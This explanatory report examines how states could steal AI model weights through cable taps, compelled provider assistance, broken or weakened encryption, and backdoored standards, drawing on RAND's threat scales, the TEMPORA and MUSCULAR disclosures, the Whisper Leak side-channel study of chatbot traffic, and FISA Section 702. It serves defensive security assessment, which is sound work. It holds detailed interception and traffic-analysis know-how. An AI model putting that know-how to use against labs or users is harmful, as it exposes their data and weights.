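# Attacks on AI labs that only states can carry out, and how security assessments can account for them

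## Which attacks on an AI lab are open only to states?

A state-only avenue is a way of attacking an organisation that depends on legal authority, control of infrastructure or secret knowledge that only a government has. Four matter most to AI labs. A state can tap the backbone cables that carry internet traffic. It can order a cloud or telecom company to help it in secret. It may be able to break encryption that everyone else trusts, and it can try to weaken an encryption standard or product before anyone adopts it. Labs check their defences by paying security firms to attack them, but these firms can't do any of the four. A lab can therefore pass every test and still know little about how it would fare against a capable intelligence service.

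Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, which the American research organisation published in 2024.

### What there is to steal, and who tests the locks

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. RAND (2024) cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and the developers also needed the data and the research. Running a trained model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words), by the estimate RAND used. A state that steals the weights avoids the cost of training and can use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. RAND expects that future models may matter to national security, which would give intelligence services a reason to steal their weights.

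Weights take up terabytes, which helps the defender a little, because sending one terabyte over a gigabit-per-second line takes more than two hours, long enough for someone to notice. But a thief who already has an encrypted copy of the weights needs only the key, which is typically 32 bytes, and a thief who is still outside the building may be after only an engineer's password. For this reason, RAND counts an attack as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if other attacks are needed to finish the job. Attacks that only states can carry out should be judged the same way. A cable tap, for example, might capture the weights as they move between two data centres, or it might capture a single login.

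A red team is a group of testers whom an organisation hires to attack it. They send deceptive emails, look for software flaws, try to talk their way past reception, and report how far they got. RAND first asks for outside testing at the second of its five levels of defence. At the third, it asks for an elite external team with substantial funding and access to the lab's designs and code.

A lab can permit testers to attack its own machines and offices, but not a telecom operator's cable under the street. No contract gives testers the power to compel a cloud company to do anything.

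### Encryption in plain words

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Encryption at rest protects stored data, so a burglar who steals a disk can't read its contents. Encryption in transit protects data from wiretappers while it is being transmitted. The security of stored data depends heavily on key custody, meaning who holds the keys, because a thief would have to steal the keys from that holder or a government would have to order the holder to provide access.

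Neither kind protects data while a chip is working with it, because the chip normally needs the data unscrambled. Confidential computing is a hardware technique meant to protect data in use, even from the people who run the machine. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured it as a next step, though in mid-2024 RAND judged it not yet ready for production.

Two computers with no previous contact need a way to agree on a secret key over a line that others may be reading. This is called key exchange, and the classic method, Diffie–Hellman, uses remainders after division. Suppose both sides publicly agree on the numbers 23 and 5. One side secretly picks 6, computes 5 to the power 6, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 8. The other secretly picks 15, does the same calculation and sends 19. The first side then raises 19 to the power 6, the second raises 8 to the power 15, and after dividing by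 23 both get a remainder of 2, which is their shared secret. An eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 8 and 19 but neither secret power. With numbers this small, anyone can find the powers by trying all the possibilities. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, or a related method based on curves, and their safety rests on the belief that nobody has a fast way to work out the secret powers from the numbers sent.

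A key exchange does not verify either side's identity, so an attacker in the middle could run one exchange with each side and read everything that passes. Sites guard against this with certificates, which are statements that a particular key belongs to a particular site, signed by an authority that browsers and other software already trust. An attacker who breaks into an authority can issue false certificates. This happened in 2011 at the Dutch authority DigiNotar, and RAND notes that the false certificates exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranian users.

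A random number generator supplies every secret number in these procedures. An attacker who can predict the generator's output can work out the keys without attacking the encryption. Reports allege that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, put a flaw that makes this possible into a generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. A deliberate weakness that only those who know of it can use is called a backdoor.

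### RAND's scales and scores

RAND listed 38 distinct ways of getting at the weights (attack vectors) and sorted them into nine categories, from unauthorised code to human intelligence. It also described attackers by operational capacity (OC), from OC1 to OC5.

| Level | Rough size of one operation | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
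| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with access | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several trades, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Many intelligence agencies and leading state-sponsored groups |
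| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, with state resources and access built over decades | The few operations that the most capable states put first |

Each of RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, describes a system meant to thwart the attacker with the same number on the OC scale. RAND says an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most OC4 operations, but it describes SL5 more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to" thwart most OC5 operations. In 2024, RAND said that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

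RAND's definition of OC5 includes access to state resources "such as legal cover, interception of communication infrastructure, and more". RAND uses the same phrase for OC4, and it estimates that the leading cyber nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. Interception and legal cover are therefore available to intelligence agencies for routine operations, and a lab can face them without being a head of state's top priority.

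RAND then scored each vector from 1 to 5 for each kind of attacker. A 1 means a single operation has up to a 20 percent chance of success, a 5 means more than 80 percent, and each score in between covers another 20 points. RAND assumed the target was an average tech company with SL1 defences, plus any particular defence that the attack is aimed at.

The scores are based on interviews with about 30 experts (32 in RAND's methods chapter, 31 in its conclusion). Six were government national security staff, six were from the security industry, and fourteen worked at frontier AI companies. RAND showed them draft scores, took corrections, and brought some of them together in workshops. Most commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and RAND describes the results as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than as averages. The scores are best read as informed guesses that exclude outlying opinions.

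RAND reports that eight vectors are likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but likely feasible for OC4 or OC5. It does not list them in its text, and its score table has nine rows that fit the description:

- evading physical access controls, getting a chosen candidate hired, and what RAND calls organizational leverage attacks, which all score 3 at OC4 and 5 at OC5
- armed break-in, at 2 and 4
- model extraction (inferring the weights from a model's answers), side-channel attacks (reading secrets from leaked signals such as radio emissions or power use), and breaking into tamper-resistant hardware, all at 2 and 3
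- intentional backdoors, at 2 and 2
- military takeover, at 1 and 2

Leave out military takeover, the only one still infeasible at OC4, and the count is eight.

Of the eight vectors, only intentional backdoors correspond to one of the four avenues. Wiretapping is not among the eight because it scores 2 at OC3. RAND's entry for it covers everything from a microphone in a meeting room, which a crime syndicate can manage, to a tap on the internet backbone. RAND assessed how likely each kind of attacker was to succeed, not what gives an attacker its advantage. An assessor who treats the eight vectors as the list of attacks only states can carry out will therefore test for the wrong ones.

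The scores are also least reliable for OC4 and OC5, the categories that matter most here. RAND found that experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3. Their opinions varied a lot on wiretaps, supply chains and human intelligence, but relatively little on encryption flaws and backdoors. Some experts thought that RAND's SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others thought that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

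The estimates may be too low. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Most of the analysis also assumes a foreign state that wants to copy the weights secretly, so the scores mostly leave out a lab's own government, which has courts and police. RAND warns that a lab will have a significantly harder time in a country whose intelligence services have a history of using state power at home.

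### What makes an avenue state-only

One workable test of whether an attack is open only to states is whether a private group with unlimited money, talent and time, and no scruples, could carry it out. If it could, the attack is not state-only, even if a state would be much better at it. States have three advantages that such a group would lack.

A state can use its legal authority to force others to help with an attack. A government with jurisdiction over a cloud company can order it to hand over a customer's data and forbid it to tell the customer. A criminal who wants the same data must hack the company or corrupt an employee, and the company will resist if it notices. Legal authority also protects a state's officers from arrest, but this matters less because criminals routinely operate without that protection.

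Position in the network means control over the places where other people's traffic passes, such as the stations where undersea cables come ashore. A criminal gang might tap a single local line, but it could not copy the traffic through a country's internet exchange points for years.

Secret knowledge is mathematics or engineering not yet discovered in open research, and it does not stay secret forever. The United States learned during the Second World War that electronic equipment leaks readable signals, but the first unclassified paper on the subject appeared in 1985. Until then, no private tester could have checked a client for the problem. Researchers have since extracted decryption keys from a computer from outside the room, using about $3,000 of equipment. Any list of attacks that require secret knowledge therefore needs a date, and nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows what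 belongs on it today.

Several attacks that people associate with spies are also open to attackers other than states. The table starts with the entries closest to the four avenues, then gives RAND's scores for three of these spy-associated attacks and similar ones.

| Entry in RAND's list | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Vendors with access to information | 2 | 3 | 4 |
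| Encryption or authentication flaws | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Intentional backdoors | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Individual zero-days | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Zero-days at scale | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Direct physical access | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 2 | 4 |

A zero-day is a software flaw that the vendor does not yet know about, so no fix exists. States hoard zero-days, but they are also sold on an open market, at prices RAND puts between $10,000 and $2.5 million, and the private company NSO Group sold its clients a way into any iPhone for years. A state's advantage is in supply, which it can increase through legal authority. Chinese law, for example, requires researchers to disclose such flaws to the state before they tell the vendor. RAND argues that defending against someone with fifty zero-days is a different task from defending against someone with two. Even so, each zero-day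 attack ends with the intruder running code on a machine, and a lab can give its testers the same access and watch what they do with it.

Bribery needs cash and a weak or angry employee. RAND gives OC3 attackers a 4 for it, the same score as an ordinary intelligence operation. RAND's follow-up on protecting the research techniques behind AI models, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), kept the attacker scale and extended the list to 44 vectors. Its participants rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible at every level, including OC1. Those ratings probably overstate the danger to weights from the weakest attackers, because an employee can reveal a technique in conversation but not terabytes of weights. They still suggest that states are not the only attackers who can turn employees.

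Red teams already test physical break-ins, and RAND asks for tests of building security from SL3 upwards. Its example of an armed break-in is a raid on a Chicago data centre in which the attackers incapacitated the guard and took server equipment, at a site that thieves had already hit three times in two years. That seems inconsistent with a score of 1 for crime syndicates, though stealing servers to sell is easier than stealing the right ones. A tester will not assault a guard, but can have the lab assume the guard is out of action and start from inside the door. A military takeover does require something close to a state's force, but the lab would hardly need an assessor to recognise one.

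The scores also show that an avenue open only to states can be unreliable. RAND gives its strongest attackers only a 20 to 40 percent chance of success with an intentional backdoor, and more than 80 percent with a bribe, so an intelligence service that can choose will often choose the bribe. The four avenues also matter to an assessor because the usual tests do not cover them. A private tester can approximate such an attack by searching for the conditions that would make it worthwhile, or by starting from the position it would have given the attacker, a method known as assumed compromise.

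| Avenue | What it needs | What it yields against a lab | Nearest thing a private tester can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tapping backbone cables | Control of cables, landing stations or exchange points; capacity to store and search what passes | Copies of traffic between the lab, its cloud provider and its staff; readable content wherever encryption is missing or later fails | Record traffic on the lab's own links and look for anything an outsider could read |
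| Ordering a provider to help in secret | Jurisdiction over a cloud, telecom or software company, and power to impose silence | Stored data, any keys the provider holds, possibly changes to the service itself | Start with a provider administrator's access and see what it reaches; trace who holds each key |
| Breaking trusted encryption | Unpublished mathematics or exceptional computing power | The content of recorded traffic; in some cases forged credentials | Check algorithms and key lengths against published attacks; give the testers decrypted traffic and see how far it takes them |
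| Weakening a standard or product before adoption | Influence over a standards body or manufacturer, and knowledge of the hidden flaw | Predictable keys or an open door wherever the lab uses the product | List the algorithms and products the lab relies on; assume one has failed and test whether another layer holds |

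## What can a state learn by tapping cables?

A state that taps a cable copies the traffic inside it without touching the computers at either end. In 2013, leaked documents revealed that British and American agencies were doing this to Google and Yahoo, which guarded their data centres closely but left the links between them exposed. An AI lab that sends model weights from one data centre to another may have the same weak point.

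### From the cable to the analyst

Most internet traffic travels through fibre-optic cables as pulses of light. The British Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (2015) published a description from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, of one transatlantic cable. The cable contains eight fibres, which together carry 47 channels, or bearers, at 10 gigabits per second each. About 100,000 bearers join up the global internet. Computers split each message into packets that may take different routes, so a tap on one bearer can miss part of a message.

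An interviewee on an LSE blog described the British tap as an optical splitter, which diverts some of the light into a second fibre. The rest of the light still carries every packet to its destination, so the tap doesn't change the receiver's logs. The cable operator might notice the weaker signal, but may have fitted the splitter itself. Computerworld reported that companies secretly attached GCHQ's probes to transatlantic cables where they come ashore, apparently because the law required it.

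Bulk interception means copying large flows of communications in this way and searching them afterwards. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021) divides the process into four stages, which may overlap in practice:

1. **Copying.** The agency intercepts packets in bulk and stores them for a time, along with data about who sent them, to whom and when. It may discard traffic of a kind unlikely to interest it.
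2. **Selection.** Software searches the stored packets, using either a "strong selector" such as an email address or a complex query that combines several criteria.
3. **Examination.** An analyst looks at the selected material for the first time.
4. **Retention and use.** The agency keeps the results, writes reports from them and may share them with other agencies, including foreign ones.

The court found that the British system violated the right to privacy, partly because nobody independent of the government had to authorise the interception. It still allowed European states to use bulk interception for national security if they have adequate safeguards.

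GCHQ filters heavily at every stage. The opening statement of the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Privacy and Security Inquiry* (2015) describes two of GCHQ's main processing systems. One compares traffic with a list of known targets' identifiers and collects only the matches. The other covers fewer bearers, discards most of their traffic, and runs complex searches on the rest. Analysts then read a tiny share of the results. The committee concluded that this was not blanket surveillance. Just Security, an American legal site, called that conclusion problematic. The dispute is about the privacy of whole populations and matters less to a lab, because a state that taps only a tiny percentage of the world's bearers can still collect the lab's traffic if it is on one of them.

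Targeted collection starts from a named target. At the time of the committee's inquiry, a British targeted warrant covered one person or one set of premises, with a few exceptions for defined groups. It had to list the addresses and numbers to intercept, and it could not be used to collect messages sent before a minister signed it. Targeted collection can also take place on the backbone. The American government says that under its Upstream programme, the NSA acquires communications to, from or about specific "tasked selectors" linked to foreigners abroad. The court quoted this description alongside leaked documents that suggested broader access.

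Targeted and bulk collection can use the same physical tap, but they differ in what the agency keeps. Targeted collection requires the agency to name the lab before the traffic passes. If the agency keeps a bulk copy, an analyst who learns on Thursday that a lab moved a new model on Tuesday may still be able to retrieve it. A lab prominent enough to be a target is exposed to both methods, because the agency already knows its name and can look up its network addresses.

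### TEMPORA and MUSCULAR

TEMPORA was GCHQ's system for storing and searching traffic from fibre-optic cables. The Guardian revealed it in June 2013, using documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, in a story reprinted as The Hindu's *U.K. system churns out more ‘metadata than NSA’* (2013). GCHQ had tapped more than 200 cables and could process data from at least 46 of them at a time. It handled 600 million "telephone events" a day, and about 300 GCHQ analysts and 250 from the NSA sifted the results. It could store cable data for up to 30 days. The interviewee on the LSE blog was more precise, saying that GCHQ kept content for three days and metadata, which records who contacted whom and when, for 30. *Enemies of the Internet 2014* (2014) names seven telecom companies that helped, including British Telecom, Verizon and Vodafone Cable.

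The Guardian's 200 "cables" may have been bearers. The parliamentary committee said that GCHQ could reach only a small percentage of bearers and used only a very small percentage of those. Two hundred bearers would be 0.2 percent of the world's total, which fits that account better than 200 cables would. If each cable carried 47 bearers, 200 cables would carry 9,400, or more than 9 percent of the total.

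The British government has neither confirmed nor denied that TEMPORA existed under that name, and the figures for its size come from leaked documents. The capability itself is well established, because the government has acknowledged bulk interception and the committee's description of GCHQ's systems does not depend on the leaks. Britain's Bulk Powers Review of 2016, in a passage held in the GUARDINT archive, reports that just under half of GCHQ's intelligence reporting was based on data from bulk interception.

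MUSCULAR is the closer parallel to an attack on an AI lab. GCHQ and the NSA copied whole data flows from the private links between Google's data centres and between Yahoo's. The Washington Post revealed this in October 2013, in an article that The Tico Times reprinted as *NSA infiltrates links to Yahoo, Google data centers worldwide, Snowden documents say* (2013), but it did not identify the interception points. The two companies synchronised their data centres on four continents over thousands of miles of fibre, which they had reportedly bought or leased for their exclusive use. Yahoo sometimes sent entire email archives from one data centre to another.

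GCHQ put the copied traffic into a buffer that held three to five days' worth. NSA tools then decoded the special formats that the two companies used internally. Filters picked out what the agency wanted and discarded bulky traffic it didn't, such as the output of the program that indexes web pages for Google's search engine. In the 30 days before 9 January 2013, the operation sent 181,280,466 new records to NSA headquarters, about six million a day. Some held only metadata, while others included text, audio or video.

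Tapping the cables worked because Google encrypted users' connections only as far as the edge of its own network, and data then travelled between its data centres unencrypted. An NSA slide showed the point where the public internet met Google's internal network in a hand-drawn sketch, with a smiley face and a note that encryption was "added and removed here!"

When the NSA tapped Google's and Yahoo's cables under MUSCULAR, it could already obtain data from their users' accounts through PRISM, a programme that required American companies to hand over data matching court-approved search terms. The tap was outside the United States. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google 'outraged' by NSA targeting of international data centers* explained that the secret intelligence court had no oversight there. In 2011, a judge of that court had ruled that a similar but much smaller operation on American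 soil was illegal. An agency that can get data from a company by legal order may therefore still tap the company's cables, especially abroad.

Google said it was "troubled" and had not known about the interception. In a statement quoted in Democracy Now!'s *NSA Secretly Breaking Into Google, Yahoo Data Links* (2013), its chief legal officer said the company was "outraged". A month earlier, before the Post contacted the company about MUSCULAR, Google's head of security engineering had announced that the company was racing to encrypt the links between its data centres. Yahoo said it had not given any government agency access to its data centres, but it had not announced plans to encrypt the links between them when the story appeared.

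The American government declined to confirm or deny the programme. The Post based its account on leaked documents and interviews with officials. Other outlets that ran the story, including the Los Angeles Times in *NSA reportedly collecting data secretly from Google, Yahoo* (2013), were relaying the Post, so they don't independently confirm it. But Google's rush to encrypt its links shows that its engineers took this kind of tapping seriously before the Post reported it.

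### What crosses an AI lab's outside lines

A lab that serves a model from several data centres has to send each one a copy of the weights. If the model has one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and stores each in two bytes, the copy is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A 100-gigabit-per-second link would carry it in 160 seconds, and a single 10-gigabit-per-second bearer of the kind GCHQ described would take just under 27 minutes.

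The size of the weights makes them harder for an intruder to steal, but it does not protect them from a tap. The lab sends the file itself, so it expects a large transfer in its logs, and a passive tap adds nothing to those logs. A state can obtain the model by recording a single unencrypted transfer of the weights.

The state would still have to store the traffic, filter it and fill any gaps. A full 100-gigabit link carries about 1.1 petabytes a day (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes), so a three-day buffer would need more than 3 petabytes of storage. Filters designed to find emails might discard a huge file of numbers unless someone had set them to keep it. If the packets took several routes, the copy could have gaps that the state would have to fill from a later transfer. A private line between two data centres reduces these difficulties, since it carries little except the lab's own traffic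 and may carry all of it. An agency that had already decoded Google's and Yahoo's internal file formats could probably decode the lab's too.

Besides weights, a tap could collect checkpoints (copies of a model saved at intervals during training) when labs move them, and the smaller messages that labs' customers and staff constantly send.

| What crosses the line | What a tap yields without encryption | What a tap still yields with ordinary encryption |
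|---|---|---|
| Finished weights sent to other data centres | The model | The size and date of the transfer, and which sites were involved |
| Checkpoints | An earlier version of the model, possibly almost as good as the final one | The timing of saves, and perhaps the progress of a training run |
| Customer queries and the answers to them | The full text, including customers' secrets | Who uses the service and when, and sometimes the topic |
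| Staff email, logins and remote work | Passwords, code and research plans | Who communicates with whom, from where and how often |

Staff traffic can be worth collecting even if the model weights never leave the building. An agency can follow one engineer by searching traffic it has already copied, using that person's email address as a selector. This kind of targeting does not involve monitoring the person's devices, as the European Court of Human Rights pointed out, so a search of the engineer's laptop would find no sign of it.

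A state that controls a cable may also be able to alter traffic or insert its own, such as by posing as a website an employee is trying to visit. Techdirt's *NSA Breaks Into Yahoo And Google's Data Centers Without Their Knowledge* mentions leaked documents that appeared to show the NSA getting between users and Google in this way. Interfering with traffic could give an attacker a foothold inside the lab, which passive copying cannot do. It is also riskier for the attacker, because the altered packets reach the lab's machines, where someone may record and recognise them. Encryption with properly checked certificates blocks most of these attempts, unless the attacker can forge a certificate.

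### What encryption hides and what it leaves visible

Sound encryption turns the 2-terabyte copy into noise. The state can store it in the hope of breaking it in future, but it can't run the model. It can still see which network addresses exchanged data, when, and how much. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, adds only a small constant amount to the size of each piece of data:

size of encrypted data = size of original data + a constant

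An agency that sees 2 terabytes leave a training site for several other data centres could guess that a model with about a trillion parameters is close to release. The guess could be wrong if the lab compressed the file or used one byte per parameter instead of two.

The same property reveals information about chatbot conversations. Most chatbots send their answers a few words at a time so users don't have to wait. Each piece crosses the network separately, and its size and timing depend on what the model is writing. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether someone who sees only this encrypted traffic could tell what a conversation is about.

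The two Microsoft researchers used a language model to write 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, and put each version to a chatbot 100 times. For comparison, they asked 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora once each. They inserted extra spaces at random so that every query was different and providers would not return stored answers. They recorded the sizes and arrival times of the encrypted pieces for 28 models. They then trained three kinds of classifier to pick out the money-laundering conversations, and tested them on wordings not used in training.

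McDonald and Bar Or scored their classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines precision (the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic) with recall (the share of conversations about the topic that are flagged). A perfect score is 100 percent, and guessing would score about 50, according to them. Their best classifier scored at least 98 percent for 13 of the 28 models and more than 97 percent for 17. (They write that 17 exceeded 98 percent, which does not match their table.) Scores were lower for Google's Gemini models, at 82 to 84 percent, and lowest for Amazon's Nova models, at 71 to 78 percent.

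Conversations about any one sensitive topic would be rare in real surveillance, so the researchers projected their results to a setting with 10,000 ordinary conversations for each one on the topic. They calculated that, for 17 models, an eavesdropper could identify a fifth of the conversations on the topic without flagging any ordinary ones.

That projection is fragile because it appears to rest on a small test. The figures in their table are consistent with a test on about 2,343 ordinary conversations, a fifth of the Quora questions. One false alarm in that test scales up to about 4.3 in every 10,000 conversations. A classifier that catches half of the target conversations would then make 0.5 correct flags for every 4.3 wrong ones, a precision of 10.5 percent, which matches the table's figure for four of the models at that level of recall. A projected precision of 100 percent therefore means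 that the classifier raised no false alarm in a couple of thousand conversations, too few to predict its performance on millions. McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise a conservative reading.

A state might do better than two researchers, though. They collected 121,111 conversations with one model, GPT-4o, and their classifiers improved as the training data grew. A state could collect far more data. It could also watch the same person over many conversations, so a single false alarm would matter less.

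They tried three remedies, and each helped only partly with GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect. Adding random padding to each piece lowered the classifier's score from 97.5 to 92.9 percent. Sending words in larger batches lowered it from 98.2 to 94.8 percent, although batching worked much better for most other models. Mixing in fake packets lowered it from 98.1 to 93.3 percent and typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

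The researchers began warning providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced defences in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined to act or never replied. All the published scores predate these fixes. McDonald and Bar Or judged that padding probably removes the practical risk from the techniques known at the time, but not necessarily from better ones.

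Anyone who can watch a user's connection, including the operator of a café's Wi-Fi, can attempt this kind of traffic analysis, but a state can watch millions of connections at once. The attack does not recover weights, so for a lab it mainly threatens the privacy of customers and of staff who use chatbots in their research.

### What an assessor can check

An assessor can rarely tell whether an agency has tapped a particular cable, but can establish what a tap would yield. The first step is to list every line that leaves the lab's premises, including those to cloud providers, other data centres, branch offices and people working from home. Contracts, telecom bills and router settings can reveal any lines missing from the lab's own network diagram, such as a backup line or a temporary connection set up for one urgent transfer.

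For each line, the assessor should record who owns the fibre and who runs the equipment at both ends. A "private" line is reserved for one customer by contract, but its fibre may still run through another company's buildings and another country's territory. A lab's engineers may wrongly believe that such a line is safe, as Google's and Yahoo's engineers did.

The assessor then needs to know where encryption starts and stops. It should start on the machine that sends the weights and stop on the machine that receives them, and the lab should hold the keys throughout. Encryption that stops at the edge of a data centre leaves the gap shown in the NSA's sketch. If a telecom company encrypts the line with its own equipment, it probably holds the keys too, and a government may be able to order it to decrypt the traffic.

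An assessor can test these claims by putting a recognisable pattern into a dummy file, having the lab send it by the same process it uses for weights, recording the traffic as it leaves the site, and searching the recording for the pattern. Finding the pattern proves that the encryption has failed. If it doesn't appear, the assessor should still confirm in the machines' settings that encryption is on, since compression could also have disguised the pattern. Switching the encryption off during the test is also worthwhile, to see whether the transfer stops or continues in readable form. For the chatbot service, testers can repeat the Whisper Leak experiment, because McDonald and Bar Or published their code.

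Older transfers need a separate check. A lab that encrypted its lines last year may have sent models over them unencrypted the year before, and the new encryption doesn't protect copies already made. The assessor should ask when encryption began on each line and which models crossed it before then. The assessment should list any of those models that are still valuable as possibly exposed, even if every line passes today.

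## What can a government force a provider to do?

A lab's cloud or telecom company often holds the encryption keys, so a government with legal power over that company may not need to tap a cable or break encryption.

Different laws can make a provider hand over data, open its equipment to the state, change a product, or report unfixed software flaws. Nearly all of them also require the provider to keep this secret. The table lists the main laws in four countries. Here, the provider's customer is an AI lab.

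| What the company must do | Law | Who issues the order | Who reviews it | Can the customer learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over data | United States: Section 702 | Attorney General and Director of National Intelligence | A secret court approves the programme each year and hears any challenge from the company | No |
| Hand over data | United States: criminal warrants, including for data held abroad (CLOUD Act) | A judge, at the request of investigators | The same court, if the company objects | Yes, if the company tells it and no court forbids that |
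| Give access to equipment | United States: Section 702, as Congress widened it in 2024 | Attorney General and Director of National Intelligence | The same secret court | No |
| Change a product | United Kingdom: technical capability notice | A Secretary of State | A judicial commissioner (a current or former senior judge), in advance | Only with the minister's permission |
| Change a product | Australia: technical capability notice | Attorney-General, with the communications minister's approval | No judge in advance; the company can ask for an assessment by a technical expert and a former judge | Rarely; the company may publish totals |
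| Report software flaws | China: 2021 vulnerability rule | Nobody, because the duty is permanent | The rule mentions no court | Not until someone publishes the flaw |
| Support intelligence work in general | China: National Intelligence Law | Intelligence agencies | The law names no court | No |

### Handing over data

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets American intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies. Congress passed it in 2008 and let it expire in June 2026, but existing orders remain in force. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), a nonpartisan briefing for Congress, describes the procedure:

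1. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write a certification. It sets out how agencies will choose targets, handle what they collect and search it afterwards.
2. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court checks the certification against the statute and can approve it for up to a year.
3. The agencies choose the targets. The court doesn't approve individual names.
4. The two officials send a company a directive to help. The company can ask the court to change the directive or set it aside.

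Under Section 702 of FISA, a directive can demand "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary to accomplish the acquisition", and the company must keep the operation secret. Mondaq's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities* tells companies to treat a directive as compulsory legal process. Under PRISM, which uses these directives, an email provider typically receives a list of selectors and hands over the messages to and from each one.

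An American lab has some legal protection from Section 702 surveillance. Agencies may not use Section 702 to target "U.S. persons", who include citizens, permanent residents and companies incorporated in the United States. They also may not target a foreigner as a pretext for reading a particular American's messages. But they can target a foreign engineer who works for the lab from Toronto, and so collect what her American colleagues write to her. A lab incorporated and based abroad doesn't have this protection, even if all its data is stored in Virginia.

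The purpose must also be to gather foreign intelligence, which the law defines broadly enough to include information related to the country's foreign affairs. Goitein (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein* that certifications covered four topics: foreign governments and related entities, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, and the drug trade. A foreign state's AI programme would easily fit the first topic, but it is less clear that a private foreign lab would. The government has not said publicly whether it has ever used a directive to obtain model weights.

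Goitein, who runs the national security programme at the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, wants Congress to restrict the law. She reports that the number of targets rose from 89,138 in 2013 to 291,824 in 2024. House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Himes One Page Fact Sheet on FISA Section 702*, which defends the law, puts the number at 350,000. Agencies collected more than 250 million internet communications in 2011, the last year with a public total. Goitein estimates that the annual figure is now closer to a billion. Her estimate assumes that collection has grown roughly in line with the number of targets, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

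American criminal investigators can obtain data from a provider with a warrant, which requires a judge to find probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers to produce data "within such provider's possession, custody, or control", even if they store it in another country. An American court can therefore reach data that a lab stores in Frankfurt with an American cloud company. The Act also allows agreements, such as those with Britain and Australia, that let foreign governments send their own orders directly to American companies. Supporters point out that the older route, through requests between governments, could take many months. Critics object that a foreign order may have passed weaker checks than an American warrant. The agreements themselves can't require a company to be able to decrypt its customers' data.

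### Giving access to equipment

A company can hand over a customer's emails only if it can find them, which the owner of a data center that houses other people's servers usually can't do. One such company appears to have taken the government to court.

According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a company argued that for some of the services in a directive it was not an "electronic communication service provider", the only type of company that Section 702 covers. In 2022, Judge Rudolph Contreras agreed. He found that the company didn't provide communication services and had no access to communications, and he modified the directive. The government appealed and lost in 2023, according to ODNI's *Release of 2022 FISC Opinion and Order and Related 2023 Opinion*. Both rulings were published with the company's name and the nature of its services redacted. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance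 Court's *2022 FISC ECSP Opinion* (2022) notes that the government did not contest the accuracy of a declaration about the facts, so the dispute was largely about what the law meant.

NCJA's *Privacy Advocates Dispute Data Center Provision in Wiretap Bill*, a summary of a New York Times report, links the case to a data centre. Goitein, citing the same newspaper, says it was a data centre for cloud computing. The government has never confirmed this.

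Congress responded in April 2024 by widening the definition. The old definition covered telecom carriers, email and messaging services, public cloud storage and computing services, and other communication providers with access to communications. The amendment added any other service provider with "access to equipment that is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications. Congress exempted hotels, homes, restaurants, and community facilities such as libraries and hospitals.

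The text fits data centres, although it doesn't mention them. A company that rents out space, power and cooling for other people's servers provides a service, and its staff have physical access to the machines. Cloud companies already fell under the old definition, so the change matters most to a lab that keeps its own servers in someone else's building, or that uses a cloud company that does. On the same reading, the text could also cover a maintenance contractor with a pass to the server room.

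Goitein argues that the new definition covers grocery stores, barber shops and the landlords of most offices. She adds that many of these businesses can't isolate one person's messages, so their only way to comply may be to let NSA staff into their equipment. The agency would then have access to everything on it and would be on an "honor system" to keep only what it may lawfully collect. For a lab, this would resemble a break-in with the landlord's help. Disk encryption would do little to protect weights loaded on a running machine.

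Defenders of the change, whose view the Congressional Research Service also reports, think it is modest. They point to the exemptions and to the requirement that a company still be able to supply the communications of foreigners abroad. Uriarte (2024) promised the Senate Intelligence Committee's chairman, on behalf of the Justice Department, that the government would use the new wording only for a limited purpose. He explained that the drafters had kept the wording vague "to avoid unnecessarily alerting foreign adversaries". He also promised Congress a report on its use every six months, in addition to the copies of all directives that Congress already receives.

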